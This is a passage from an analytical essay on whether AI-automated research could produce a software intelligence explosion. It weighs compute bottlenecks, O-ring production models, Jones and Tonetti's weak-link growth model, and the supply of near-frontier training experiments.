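His reasons come from considering what such researchers would do and from asking people who work in AI. The researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every layer of the software, and come up with much better ideas about what to test. He notes that a washing machine factory has few equivalents, so a σ measured in manufacturing probably overstates the bottleneck. He also gives a toy case in which an unlimited number of AI researchers work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute completely. This doesn't help in practice, because AI researchers run on chips too, and imitating an experiment by thinking would take far more computation than running it.

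Inferring σ from an intuition about maximum speed also requires knowing the weight on compute. If that weight is 2/3, a ceiling of at least ten requires a ρ above about −0.18. If it is 0.3, a ρ of −0.5 is enough. The intuition is also hard to check, since nobody has watched a research field receive unlimited talent and no new equipment. Still, it is at least about AI research, while most estimates of σ come from other settings.

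A sceptic can accept a low maximum. Davidson considers this position viable and worth exploring, and Erdil (2025) comes close to taking it in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He expects that scaling up cognitive effort by many factors of ten while other inputs barely changed would cause shortages of experiment compute and data. He also thinks that most important software advances take a lot of compute to discover and work only at large scale, so small experiments would yield less than Davidson hopes.

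He and Barnett point out in the Epoch AI piece that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research work, with modest gains. You'd expect this if the ceiling is low, but also if too little of the work has been automated so far.

Erdil doesn't think these arguments are very strong. He gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few consecutive months in the next decade while the stock of compute grows no more than twofold. If the arguments failed, he would consider a software-only singularity about as likely as not.

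Progress could still speed up under a low ceiling. Suppose efficiency now triples every year, λ and β are both 1, and full automation immediately raises research effort to its ceiling. With a ceiling of 5.7, the first year brings about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace. A ceiling of 32 brings only about 3.3 years' worth, because faster research reaches the harder improvements sooner. If β is 0.5 instead, so that r is 2, the figures are about 2.6 and 5.3 years. Assuming that effort reaches its ceiling immediately overstates progress under the higher ceiling, which takes far more than a million times the labour to reach.

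## O-ring models: when one weak step spoils the whole

The inputs to the CES function are amounts, such as hours of research or numbers of chips, so it leaves out how well people or machines do the work. But a research project can have plenty of every input and still fail because one step is done badly. Economists study this kind of failure with O-ring models, named after the rubber seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The shuttle had thousands of other components, but it broke apart soon after launch in January 1986 because the O-rings had failed in the cold.

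### Multiplying qualities

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes production as a series of tasks in which any mistake can ruin the product. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, the share of the product's value that survives the worker's performance. A q of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one item in twenty, or one who always takes 5% off an item's value. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

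n · B · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ)

where n is the number of tasks and B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Kremer assumes that workers make their mistakes independently of one another.

Suppose an AI research project has ten steps, each step goes right 90% of the time, and any mistake makes the result worthless. The project then succeeds about 35% of the time. If AI raises nine of the steps to 99% and the tenth stays at 90%, the success rate rises to about 82%. Even if those nine steps were perfect, the project would succeed only 90% of the time.

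Improving the tenth step also becomes more valuable as the others get better. When all ten steps are at 90%, raising one to 99% adds about 3.5 percentage points to the success rate. Once the other nine are at 99%, the same improvement adds about 8 points. This is why, in Kremer's theory, firms with excellent staff pay the most for another excellent worker, and small differences in skill turn into large differences in wages. If quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output and the reward for skill in every other task both fall by 75%.

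The order of the steps matters too. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. If their work was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. A late mistake wastes more work than an early one, so the best worker should do the last step. At an AI company, the equivalent step is probably deciding which changes go into the next big training run, since a bad choice there can waste months of computing.

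### Quality and quantity

When σ is below 1 in the CES function, a shortage of one task holds back the rest, but a lab can relieve it by moving more people to that task. In Kremer's model, adding people doesn't make up for poor quality. His example is that two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one.

O-ring models also have a different kind of limit, which exists only because no quality in Kremer's formula can exceed 1. If the numbers multiplied together were instead amounts of work, with each of ten tasks counting equally, the formula would be a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling. A lab that did nine of the ten tasks a thousand times faster would then get through its research about 500 times faster, whereas with σ at 0.5 and nobody reassigned it could never go more than ten times faster.

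So you can't conclude that automated research has a low speed limit just because it is "an O-ring process". Autor similarly notes in his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that a growth model by Tom Davidson and three co-authors eliminates bottlenecks "by construction" because it multiplies tasks together in Cobb-Douglas form.

The more often a lab's steps fail today, the more it can gain from improving them. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, perfecting all of them would give 2.9 times as many successful projects. If each succeeds 50% of the time, only about one project in a thousand succeeds, and perfecting nine of the steps would multiply successes by 512. The number of steps also depends partly on how you define them. Kremer notes that you could treat a waiter's work as one task with a quality of 0.97, or split it into order-taking,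 serving and billing, each with a quality of about 0.99. A long list of research steps therefore doesn't show that reliability is low unless somebody has measured how reliable those steps are.

### The focus mechanism

Firms in Kremer's model employ only people. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add machines and give each worker a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

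The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* works through the simplest case. A job has n equally demanding tasks, and a worker who spends t hours on one of them achieves quality a·t, where a is a constant. With h hours in total, the worker spends h/n hours on each task, and output is

(a·h/n)^n

The firm can rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ for a price r. If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker has h/(n−k) hours for each of the rest, and output becomes

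θ^k · (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k)

Research fits this if you divide it into four steps: choosing a problem, implementing the experiment, checking that it ran correctly, and interpreting the results. A researcher with a 40-hour week starts by spending ten hours on each. Count the quality that ten hours buys as 1, so that output is also 1. (Quality here has no upper limit, unlike Kremer's.)

| Steps AI does | Researcher's hours on each remaining step | Output if AI matches the researcher's old quality | AI quality needed to keep output at 1 |
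|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 1 |

Under these assumptions, the last column shows that a lab can hand implementation to an AI system that does it less than half as well as the researcher did and still gain overall, because the other three steps improve.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the value of automating one task depends on which other tasks are automated. An AI system that implements experiments adds about 1.4 to output if the researcher still does everything else, but about 1.6 if another system already does the checking. Economists often measure a job's "exposure" to AI by adding up the tasks that AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that such measures overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another.

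Firms may also adopt machines in bundles. Suppose renting AI for one step costs 1.45, in units of the original output. One system raises output to 2.37, which leaves 0.92 after rent, less than the 1 the lab started with. Two systems raise output to 4, which leaves 1.10. A lab that tried the tools one at a time would reject both. If AI's quality were 0.98 instead of 1, the lab's best choice would be to rent neither, so a 2% improvement in the technology moves the lab from no automation to automating half its steps.

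O-ring models also imply that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of their job, because good machine work increases the value of the steps that people still do. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, warns that this effect becomes less predictable once full automation is a credible option, since the firm then has an alternative to paying the worker. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a model in which workers also move their time between tasks. Automating a narrow set of tasks can leave demand for an occupation unchanged or raise it, but automatic switching replaced the core of telephone operators' work and sharply reduced demand for them.

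### Does more time mean better judgement?

Partial automation appeals to AI labs because it concentrates scarce judgement. A researcher who no longer writes code can spend twice as long choosing problems and reading results. Some field evidence suggests that people use freed time this way, though it comes from a supermarket. *Automation Enables Specialization* studied cashiers who normally both scan purchases and collect payment, and who took longer over payment when they scanned faster. When a machine took over one task, cashiers put more effort into the other. However, effort is much more likely to improve grocery scanning than the choice of a research problem.

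The model assumes that doubling the hours doubles the quality, which is optimistic for research taste. If quality rose only with the square root of the hours, automating two of the four steps at the old quality would double output instead of quadrupling it. Kremer's upper limit on quality would shrink the gain further, because a step that already goes right 90% of the time can improve by only about 11%. That limit fits implementation and checking, where the work is either correct or not, better than problem choice, where a great idea can be worth many times as much as a sound one.

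People may also get worse at the remaining steps if they stop doing the others. In *Workflows and Automation*, performing one task makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster of related tasks therefore adds little output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. The big gain comes when machines take over the rest of the cluster. Research is a plausible case, because researchers who run their own experiments learn from the failures what a strange result looks like.

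Autor's slides include a possible example from medicine. In the three months before four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI detection tools, doctors there found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study had no comparison group of centres without the tools, so something else may have caused the drop.

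### The last human step

In the table, automating the third step adds nothing at the old quality, and automating the fourth undoes the whole gain. Before the fourth is automated, the researcher spends all 40 hours on that step, say interpretation, and does it four times as well as before. AI would therefore have to be four times as good at it as the researcher originally was to take over without a loss. As the researcher concentrates on fewer steps, AI has to be better to take over the next one.

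But automating the last task lets the firm save the worker's whole salary. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* compares two $10 million investments, one that removes the only remaining human task and one that removes a task but leaves 19 others. The incentive to invest is much stronger when no human tasks remain. A reader replied that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable.

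Salaries probably matter less in AI research than the number of projects a lab can run. As long as one step needs a person, that number depends on how many people the lab has. If AI could do the fourth step too, even somewhat worse than a focused researcher, the lab could run as many projects as its chips allowed. The table covers only one worker's output, so it understates the value of completing the automation, although a fixed stock of chips could still limit the gain.

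A step can also be worth automating only together with its neighbours. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study "AI chains", in which AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the final output. If the output is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again. One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time for a person to check AI's attempt | AI's success rate |
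|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered separately, the first two steps should stay with people. AI fails so often at the second that checking its attempts would take nearly 12 units of time on average, while doing the step by hand takes 6. If AI does only the third step, the job takes 35.4 units of human time. If AI does all three, only about a quarter of its attempts succeed, but each takes just 4 units to check, so the job takes 15.6 units. The lab therefore saves the most time by giving AI all three steps, including one that people do better.

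Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in data on American occupations and on how people use Anthropic's models. AI is more likely to do a step in a workflow when it also does the neighbouring steps. They had to use a language model to put the occupations' tasks in order, but they find similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had ordered.

### Repetition and checking

The O-ring formula is harshest when a mistake can't be undone, as with Challenger, but most software mistakes can be fixed. Kremer also mentions an exception to his rule that quantity can't replace quality, a backup pilot who takes over if the other one fails. AI systems could provide backups cheaply. If two independent attempts at a step each succeed 90% of the time, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. Two attempts at every step would raise the success rate of the ten-step project from 35% to about 90%,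 as long as somebody can tell which attempt is right.

With retries, a weak step takes extra time and computing power instead of limiting success. How much extra depends on when the lab checks the work. If it checks the ten-step project only at the end and starts again after a failure, it needs on average 2.9 checks and 29 step runs. If it checks after every step and repeats only the step that failed, it needs about 11 checks and 11 step runs. Checking at the end is better when human attention is scarce and AI work is cheap, as Demirer and colleagues assume. If the steps include large experiments, checking early saves computing power.

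Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, find that modularity, or dividing work into independent parts, makes it easier to adopt AI in one part without reorganising the rest. Software engineers already work this way when they test components separately, which is another reason to expect the O-ring problem to be milder in coding than in building rockets.

All of this depends on good checking. Suppose AI gets a step right 30% of the time and tries again until a reviewer accepts the result. If the reviewer accepts all correct work and catches 90% of mistakes, about 81% of the accepted results are right. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, about 46% are right, and extra attempts don't raise that share. Copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes. If a third of the failures at each step come from a flaw that every copy shares, adding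 copies can't raise a step's success rate from 90% to more than about 97%, or the ten-step project's above about 71%.

Gans and Goldfarb assume that the firm knows how good its machines are, but a lab may know an AI system's average score without knowing which tasks it fails. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats this as a reason to study one's own mix of tasks before adopting a system and to decide when to check its output. If a system gets nine experiments in ten right and nothing indicates which one is wrong, somebody has to check all ten, which takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to free.

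They also take the list of tasks as given. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans instead lets firms redraw jobs as technology changes. An AI lab could have the few people with the best taste choose all its problems while others only check results. The judgement of those few would then cover far more projects than if every researcher did a share of every step.

Repeated attempts help most with implementation, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. They help less with choosing problems. A lab can ask AI for a thousand research ideas, but somebody still has to pick the good ones, and the only reliable test of an idea may be to run the experiment. If the idea works only at large scale, each failed attempt uses a large share of the lab's chips.

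## Computation became vastly cheaper while research productivity fell

Economists who expect bottlenecks to slow AI down can cite the history of computing as a precedent. Over the past half-century, computers made calculation, one kind of thinking, almost free, yet neither economic growth nor research sped up for long.

### Steady growth

William Nordhaus estimated in *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times better than people calculating by hand. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, transistors and the internet did not change that rate. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two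 at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

Computers helped productivity growth for a while. US output per hour grew about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026), and then growth faded. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) checked whether slower progress in computing could explain the slowdown. They found that the cost of computation kept falling fast until the mid-2010s, about a decade after productivity growth had slowed. They think other inputs, such as people's skills and the way firms organise work, are more likely causes.

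Jones and Tonetti find that the share of income going to computers fell by about 30% after 2000 even as computing kept getting cheaper, which suggests that computing complements other inputs (σ below 1). But the share had risen from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, when prices were also falling fast. Their model can account for both periods, because the share falls when machines get better at work they already do and rises when they take over new work. The fall since 2000 is therefore good evidence about the work computers already do, but weak evidence about machines that keep taking over new work. The figures come from 2024 statistics, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

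Jones also explains the steady 2% growth without relying on weak links. In a talk for the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), he argues that ideas get harder to find, so the economy needs a steady supply of great inventions to keep growing at the old pace. AI may only be the latest of them. He calls this the pessimistic view, and although he has spent his career studying that 2% trend, he leans towards thinking AI will change things profoundly over the next 25 years.

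### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers. It calculates the number of researchers from spending on research and development, so money for equipment counts as well as salaries.

Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an earlier version of their paper put the decline at about 6.8% a year, so productivity halved roughly every ten years. They found declines everywhere they looked, across industries,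 products and firms. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund (2020) that found the same outside the US.

Over the same decades, chip designers went from drawing circuits by hand to using design software on ever faster machines, and their research productivity fell anyway. It might have fallen further without the software, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

The decline in research productivity doesn't by itself settle whether automated research would accelerate, because ideas can get harder to find whether r is far above 1 or far below it. When growth is steady, r is the technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort. Chip density grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 6.8%, so r for chips is about 5. For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti take values from Bloom and colleagues that imply an r of a third. The value of 5 also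 applies to people and equipment growing together. A chip company that added millions of AI researchers but no new laboratories would probably get less.

AI shows the same pattern. The number of people working at the frontier has grown many times over since 2012. If algorithmic efficiency improved at a roughly steady rate, research productivity by this measure fell sharply during the field's most successful period.

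### Unlimited software

Jones concludes in a May 2026 talk that having infinite software today would make us just 2% richer, because software is about 2% of GDP.

The calculation uses the ceiling without reassignment, with the automated tasks' share of spending, s, in place of α. Output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When s is small, the percentage gain is about σ/(1−σ) times s. At σ = 0.5 this equals s, which gives the 2%. At σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti use elsewhere, the gain is less than 1%. At 0.75 it is about 6%, and at 0.9 about 20%.

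The 2% comes from the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies. It probably leaves out much of the software that banks or car makers write for themselves. More importantly, it covers only the work that software does now. An AI system that writes code might also learn to do other work, such as negotiating contracts, which would raise s above 2%. At σ = 0.5, output rises by half if s is a third, and tenfold if s is 90%.

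The formula also applies to AI labs, but there the relevant figure is programming's share of a lab's research spending, which is far more than 2%.

### The accounts behind the weak-link model

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks themselves are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti base this value on studies of how easily machinery replaces labour in general, which mostly find a σ between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on σ because the estimates also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, which makes replacement look easier.

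A firm hands a task to machines when they cost the same as people, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as machines improve relative to people. Suppose a task costs $100 either way at the switch, machines then improve 3.6% a year faster than people, and wages and machine prices stay the same. After 20 years, machines do the task for about half of what people would cost.

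Jones and Tonetti use the model to divide up past growth in American business. Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra hours and machinery don't explain, grew 1.2% a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year. But automation raises that figure even if people get no better at anything, because it concentrates them on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and with σ at 0.3 this adds about 2.4 points a year (1.7 divided by 0.7). That leaves nothing for people improving at their tasks, so machines must account for all the growth in total factor productivity. About 35% of income goes to machines, so to produce that 1.2% they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Across the sectors Jones and Tonetti study, the gap ranges from 3.2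 points in farming to 9.5 in the computer industry.

This result depends heavily on the 1.7% rate, which comes from ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate were half as high, people would have improved by up to 1.1% a year, and the gap for American business would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, which put the gap at 5 points or more, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

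### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, and these ideas improve machines a lot and people slightly. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

They consider two paths. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere". The results have changed from version to version:

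| | January 2026 paper | March 2026 paper | Jones's May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past continues: income above the old trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past continues: income above the old trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: growth rate in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Moore's Law everywhere: growth rate in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The May slides don't give years for these points, but the points fit the years in the March paper. On the fast path, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. On the slow path, this requirement makes almost no difference for 75 years.

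Growth explodes if Φ, the economy-wide counterpart of r for AI software, is above 1, and levels off if it is below 1. Φ is about 0.95 on the slow path and 2.06 on the fast one. Even on the slow path, growth eventually reaches about 19% a year, but only after a very long time.

Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ by adding the rate at which people improve to x/(1−σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and dividing the sum by the current growth rate. For the slow path this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. Raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase Φ to about 1.3, and growth would explode. Raising x alone to 4%, as in the computer industry, would increase Φ to about 2. The slow path is therefore close to the dividing line, and plausible errors in σ or x could put it on either side.

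The value of x also explains much of the delay. By ChatGPT's count, people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, halving the human share takes about 40 years, and at 4% it takes about 17. Because σ is low, the tasks people still do hold back everything else in the meantime.

The model's assumption that ideas come from spending ordinary output matters even more for AI research. It means that research is automated at the same pace as the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. An AI lab doesn't need to automate either before it can automate its own experiments, but the model can't represent a lab that automates itself before the rest of the economy.

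### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looks for early signs in the data of a singularity, a point after which growth rises sharply as improvements in information technology cascade through the economy. He thinks the key question is how well information can substitute for other inputs, which is again a question about σ.

The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises Nordhaus's six tests of whether a singularity is near. For example, productivity growth should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it has been slowing. The share of income going to capital should also head towards 100%. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not come before 2100. Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a rough update of the capital test. Capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and at that pace it would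 take about another 150 years to reach 100%.

These tests could miss an approaching explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, where the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth keeps accelerating while capital's share stays at about 36%. National statistics would also capture little of a software intelligence explosion inside a few companies, at least until its products had spread through the economy.

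### From cheap arithmetic to cheap reasoning

Earlier computers couldn't do the tasks that held research back, such as deciding which matrix to invert. Jones's own work suggests how this has changed. He used to spend an hour or two at a whiteboard solving a growth model, but when he gave one to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 Pro, he got the right answer in five minutes. He later found that o1 Pro also makes mistakes, as he and his assistants do. A chip with 100 million times as many transistors could not have solved the growth model without later software.

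Predictions that computers will never do something, or won't for a very long time, have often been wrong. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which studies progress in computer chess and Go, quotes the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who said in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, but a computer did so 19 years later.

AI progressed very rapidly as it used far more computing power. In the wider economy, growth did not change even as computing became much cheaper. But the number of AI researchers and their funding grew too, so we can't infer from this record what would have happened if only one of these had grown. Still, the economy's 2% growth rate is a poor guide to how fast a single field progresses.

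Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the related criticism that the weak-link model's building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, so it can't represent AI improving AI in particular. Companies in the model can't aim their research at the bottlenecks, although they'd have every reason to. It also has no digital workers, whose number could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than modelling them. He was criticising the January version, which had only the slow path. The March version, dated 18 days after his post, added the fast path, which speeds up machines everywhere but still has only one stock of ideas.

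I think the most important of these criticisms for AI labs is the one about aiming research at bottlenecks. If experiments hold a lab back, it can have its AI researchers work on getting more from each experiment. Chip scarcity would then matter less over time, but it would still matter if some questions require a large training run.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disputes the pace of automation instead. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% on the fast path, because he thinks robots will do general work about as well as people by around 2030. He notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He thinks σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

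Jones accepts a good part of this. Growth also explodes in his model once machines have taken over the last weak links, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He disagrees about timing. In 2005, driverless cars finished a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, and more than 20 years later they still haven't replaced most drivers. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. But this evidence mostly concerns how long the rest of the world takes to adopt a new technology, and an AI lab should adopt its own models much faster.

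*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) analysed experts' forecasts and found that the disagreement between these camps came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

McCluskey is right that a shortage of human labour stops mattering once machines can do all the work, but σ still matters because other inputs can be limited. He expects such limits after 2030, including energy. In an AI lab, the limit would probably be chips, and a low σ between chips and cognitive labour would hold the lab back whether it had thousands of human researchers or none.

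## Which input is scarce: raw compute or large experiments

The low ceilings on automated research come from assuming that cognitive labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed, but labs keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports slower growth for the industry, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Over the few months that a software intelligence explosion might take, it is still reasonable to treat the stock of chips as fixed, though the supply of experiments could still change.

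### How better algorithms change the supply

In his note for Forethought, Davidson argues that research needs compute only to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given capability and run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Experiments and researchers both increase, so neither has to become a bottleneck.

In the equation for progress, research effort becomes F(A·K, A·K_inf), where K is experiment compute and K_inf is inference compute. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, whatever σ is. Since A multiplies both inputs, effort is proportional to A, as in the simple model that ignores compute. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, even if the two inputs are strong complements.

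Davidson anticipates the reply that only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest current training runs, give a lab the information it needs. In his example, each experiment uses 1% of a lab's compute, so the lab can run at most a hundred at once, however good its algorithms are. Better algorithms make all hundred models more capable, but they improve the lab's largest model by the same factor, so the experiments are no closer to the frontier than before. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ in AI research depend heavily on whether they count raw compute or near-frontier experiments as the input.

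Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. An experiment using 1% of the total would have cost $50 million, so the remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for at most about 90 experiments of that size.

The truth may lie between these positions. Suppose each doubling of A multiplies the supply of useful experiments by 2^s. Davidson's argument corresponds to s = 1, and the reply about near-frontier experiments to s = 0. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit research, effort grows in proportion to A^s, and progress keeps accelerating only if s·r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, so s would have to be above about 0.83 at the low end and 0.53 at the high end. Better algorithms may therefore add experiments, but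 not enough to keep progress accelerating, though if σ is close to 1 this would take a long time to matter.

A lab also has some choice about s. It could stop making its largest model more capable for a while and use better algorithms to train equally capable models with less compute. Near-frontier experiments would need less compute, and the lab could build a huge workforce of AI researchers before aiming for a more capable model. But in the meantime it would learn little about which methods work beyond today's capabilities.

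### A decade of scarcer large experiments

Davidson's main answer to the near-frontier argument is that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments.

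Cunningham and colleagues collect figures showing that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips recently grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the stock can support falls by roughly a quarter each year and halves in a little over two years.

The number of experiments a lab can afford near the size of its latest flagship training run doesn't fall every year at every lab. GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI could therefore afford more of these experiments than a year earlier.

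The past decade is an imperfect test, however, because the largest runs kept growing and researchers regularly saw how algorithms behaved at new sizes. That would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed. The growth in run size may also have caused much of the measured algorithmic progress.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced newer components of small models with older ones and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same quality. Together, the improvements they tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Adding estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens,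 and networks that use only some of their parts at a time brought the total to about 76-fold.

The rest of the gain appeared only as compute grew. The biggest change was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a low standard of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute that labs used in 2017 gave about 77 times.

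At 2023 levels of compute, moving to an early Transformer gives an estimated 352-fold gain, and better balancing a model's size with its training data gives an estimated further 3.7-fold gain. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold. The two big changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. The 2023 numbers are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, so small errors in the slope of the LSTM trend could change them a lot.

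These results weaken Davidson's answer because measured progress can continue without new ideas. Suppose a lab keeps training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with ever more compute. Its algorithms seem to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Steady measured progress over a decade in which near-frontier experiments became scarcer is therefore weak evidence that research didn't need those experiments.

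Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what scale-dependent algorithms could mean for an explosion. The usual assumption is

C = A · T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A then helps as much as doubling T. For an extreme case of algorithms that need scale, they write

C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing. Doubling T to 200 would then raise the maximum capability to 40,000, which requires an A of at least 200. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers could discover many better algorithms that no lab had enough compute to use.

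They also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for anything else. If compute stopped growing, researchers could aim for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do. Economists call this "directed technical change". The explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from the past record how many such algorithms exist, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips would depend on finding them.

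Some useful improvements don't need large runs. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol worked on its own "draft model", a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the main model only has to check them. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's structure, and the resulting changes made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Better low-level code, much of which the model wrote, cut the cost of serving users by 20%, so the same chips can produce about 25% more text. These gains let a lab run more AI researchers, but they add experiments only if the lab reassigns the chips it saves to running them.

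### When small experiments predict large ones

The supply of large experiments matters less if researchers can predict their results from small ones. A language model's error, minus the part that no model can remove, falls in a nearly straight line as training compute grows, when both are plotted on logarithmic axes. If two algorithms produce parallel lines, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and researchers can identify it with a small test. If one line is steeper, that algorithm's advantage grows with scale, and researchers need several small runs of different sizes to measure the slopes.

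Testing an idea in three runs, at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the compute of the largest training run, uses 1.4% of that run's compute in total. A lab could therefore test about 70 ideas this way with the compute for one full-sized run.

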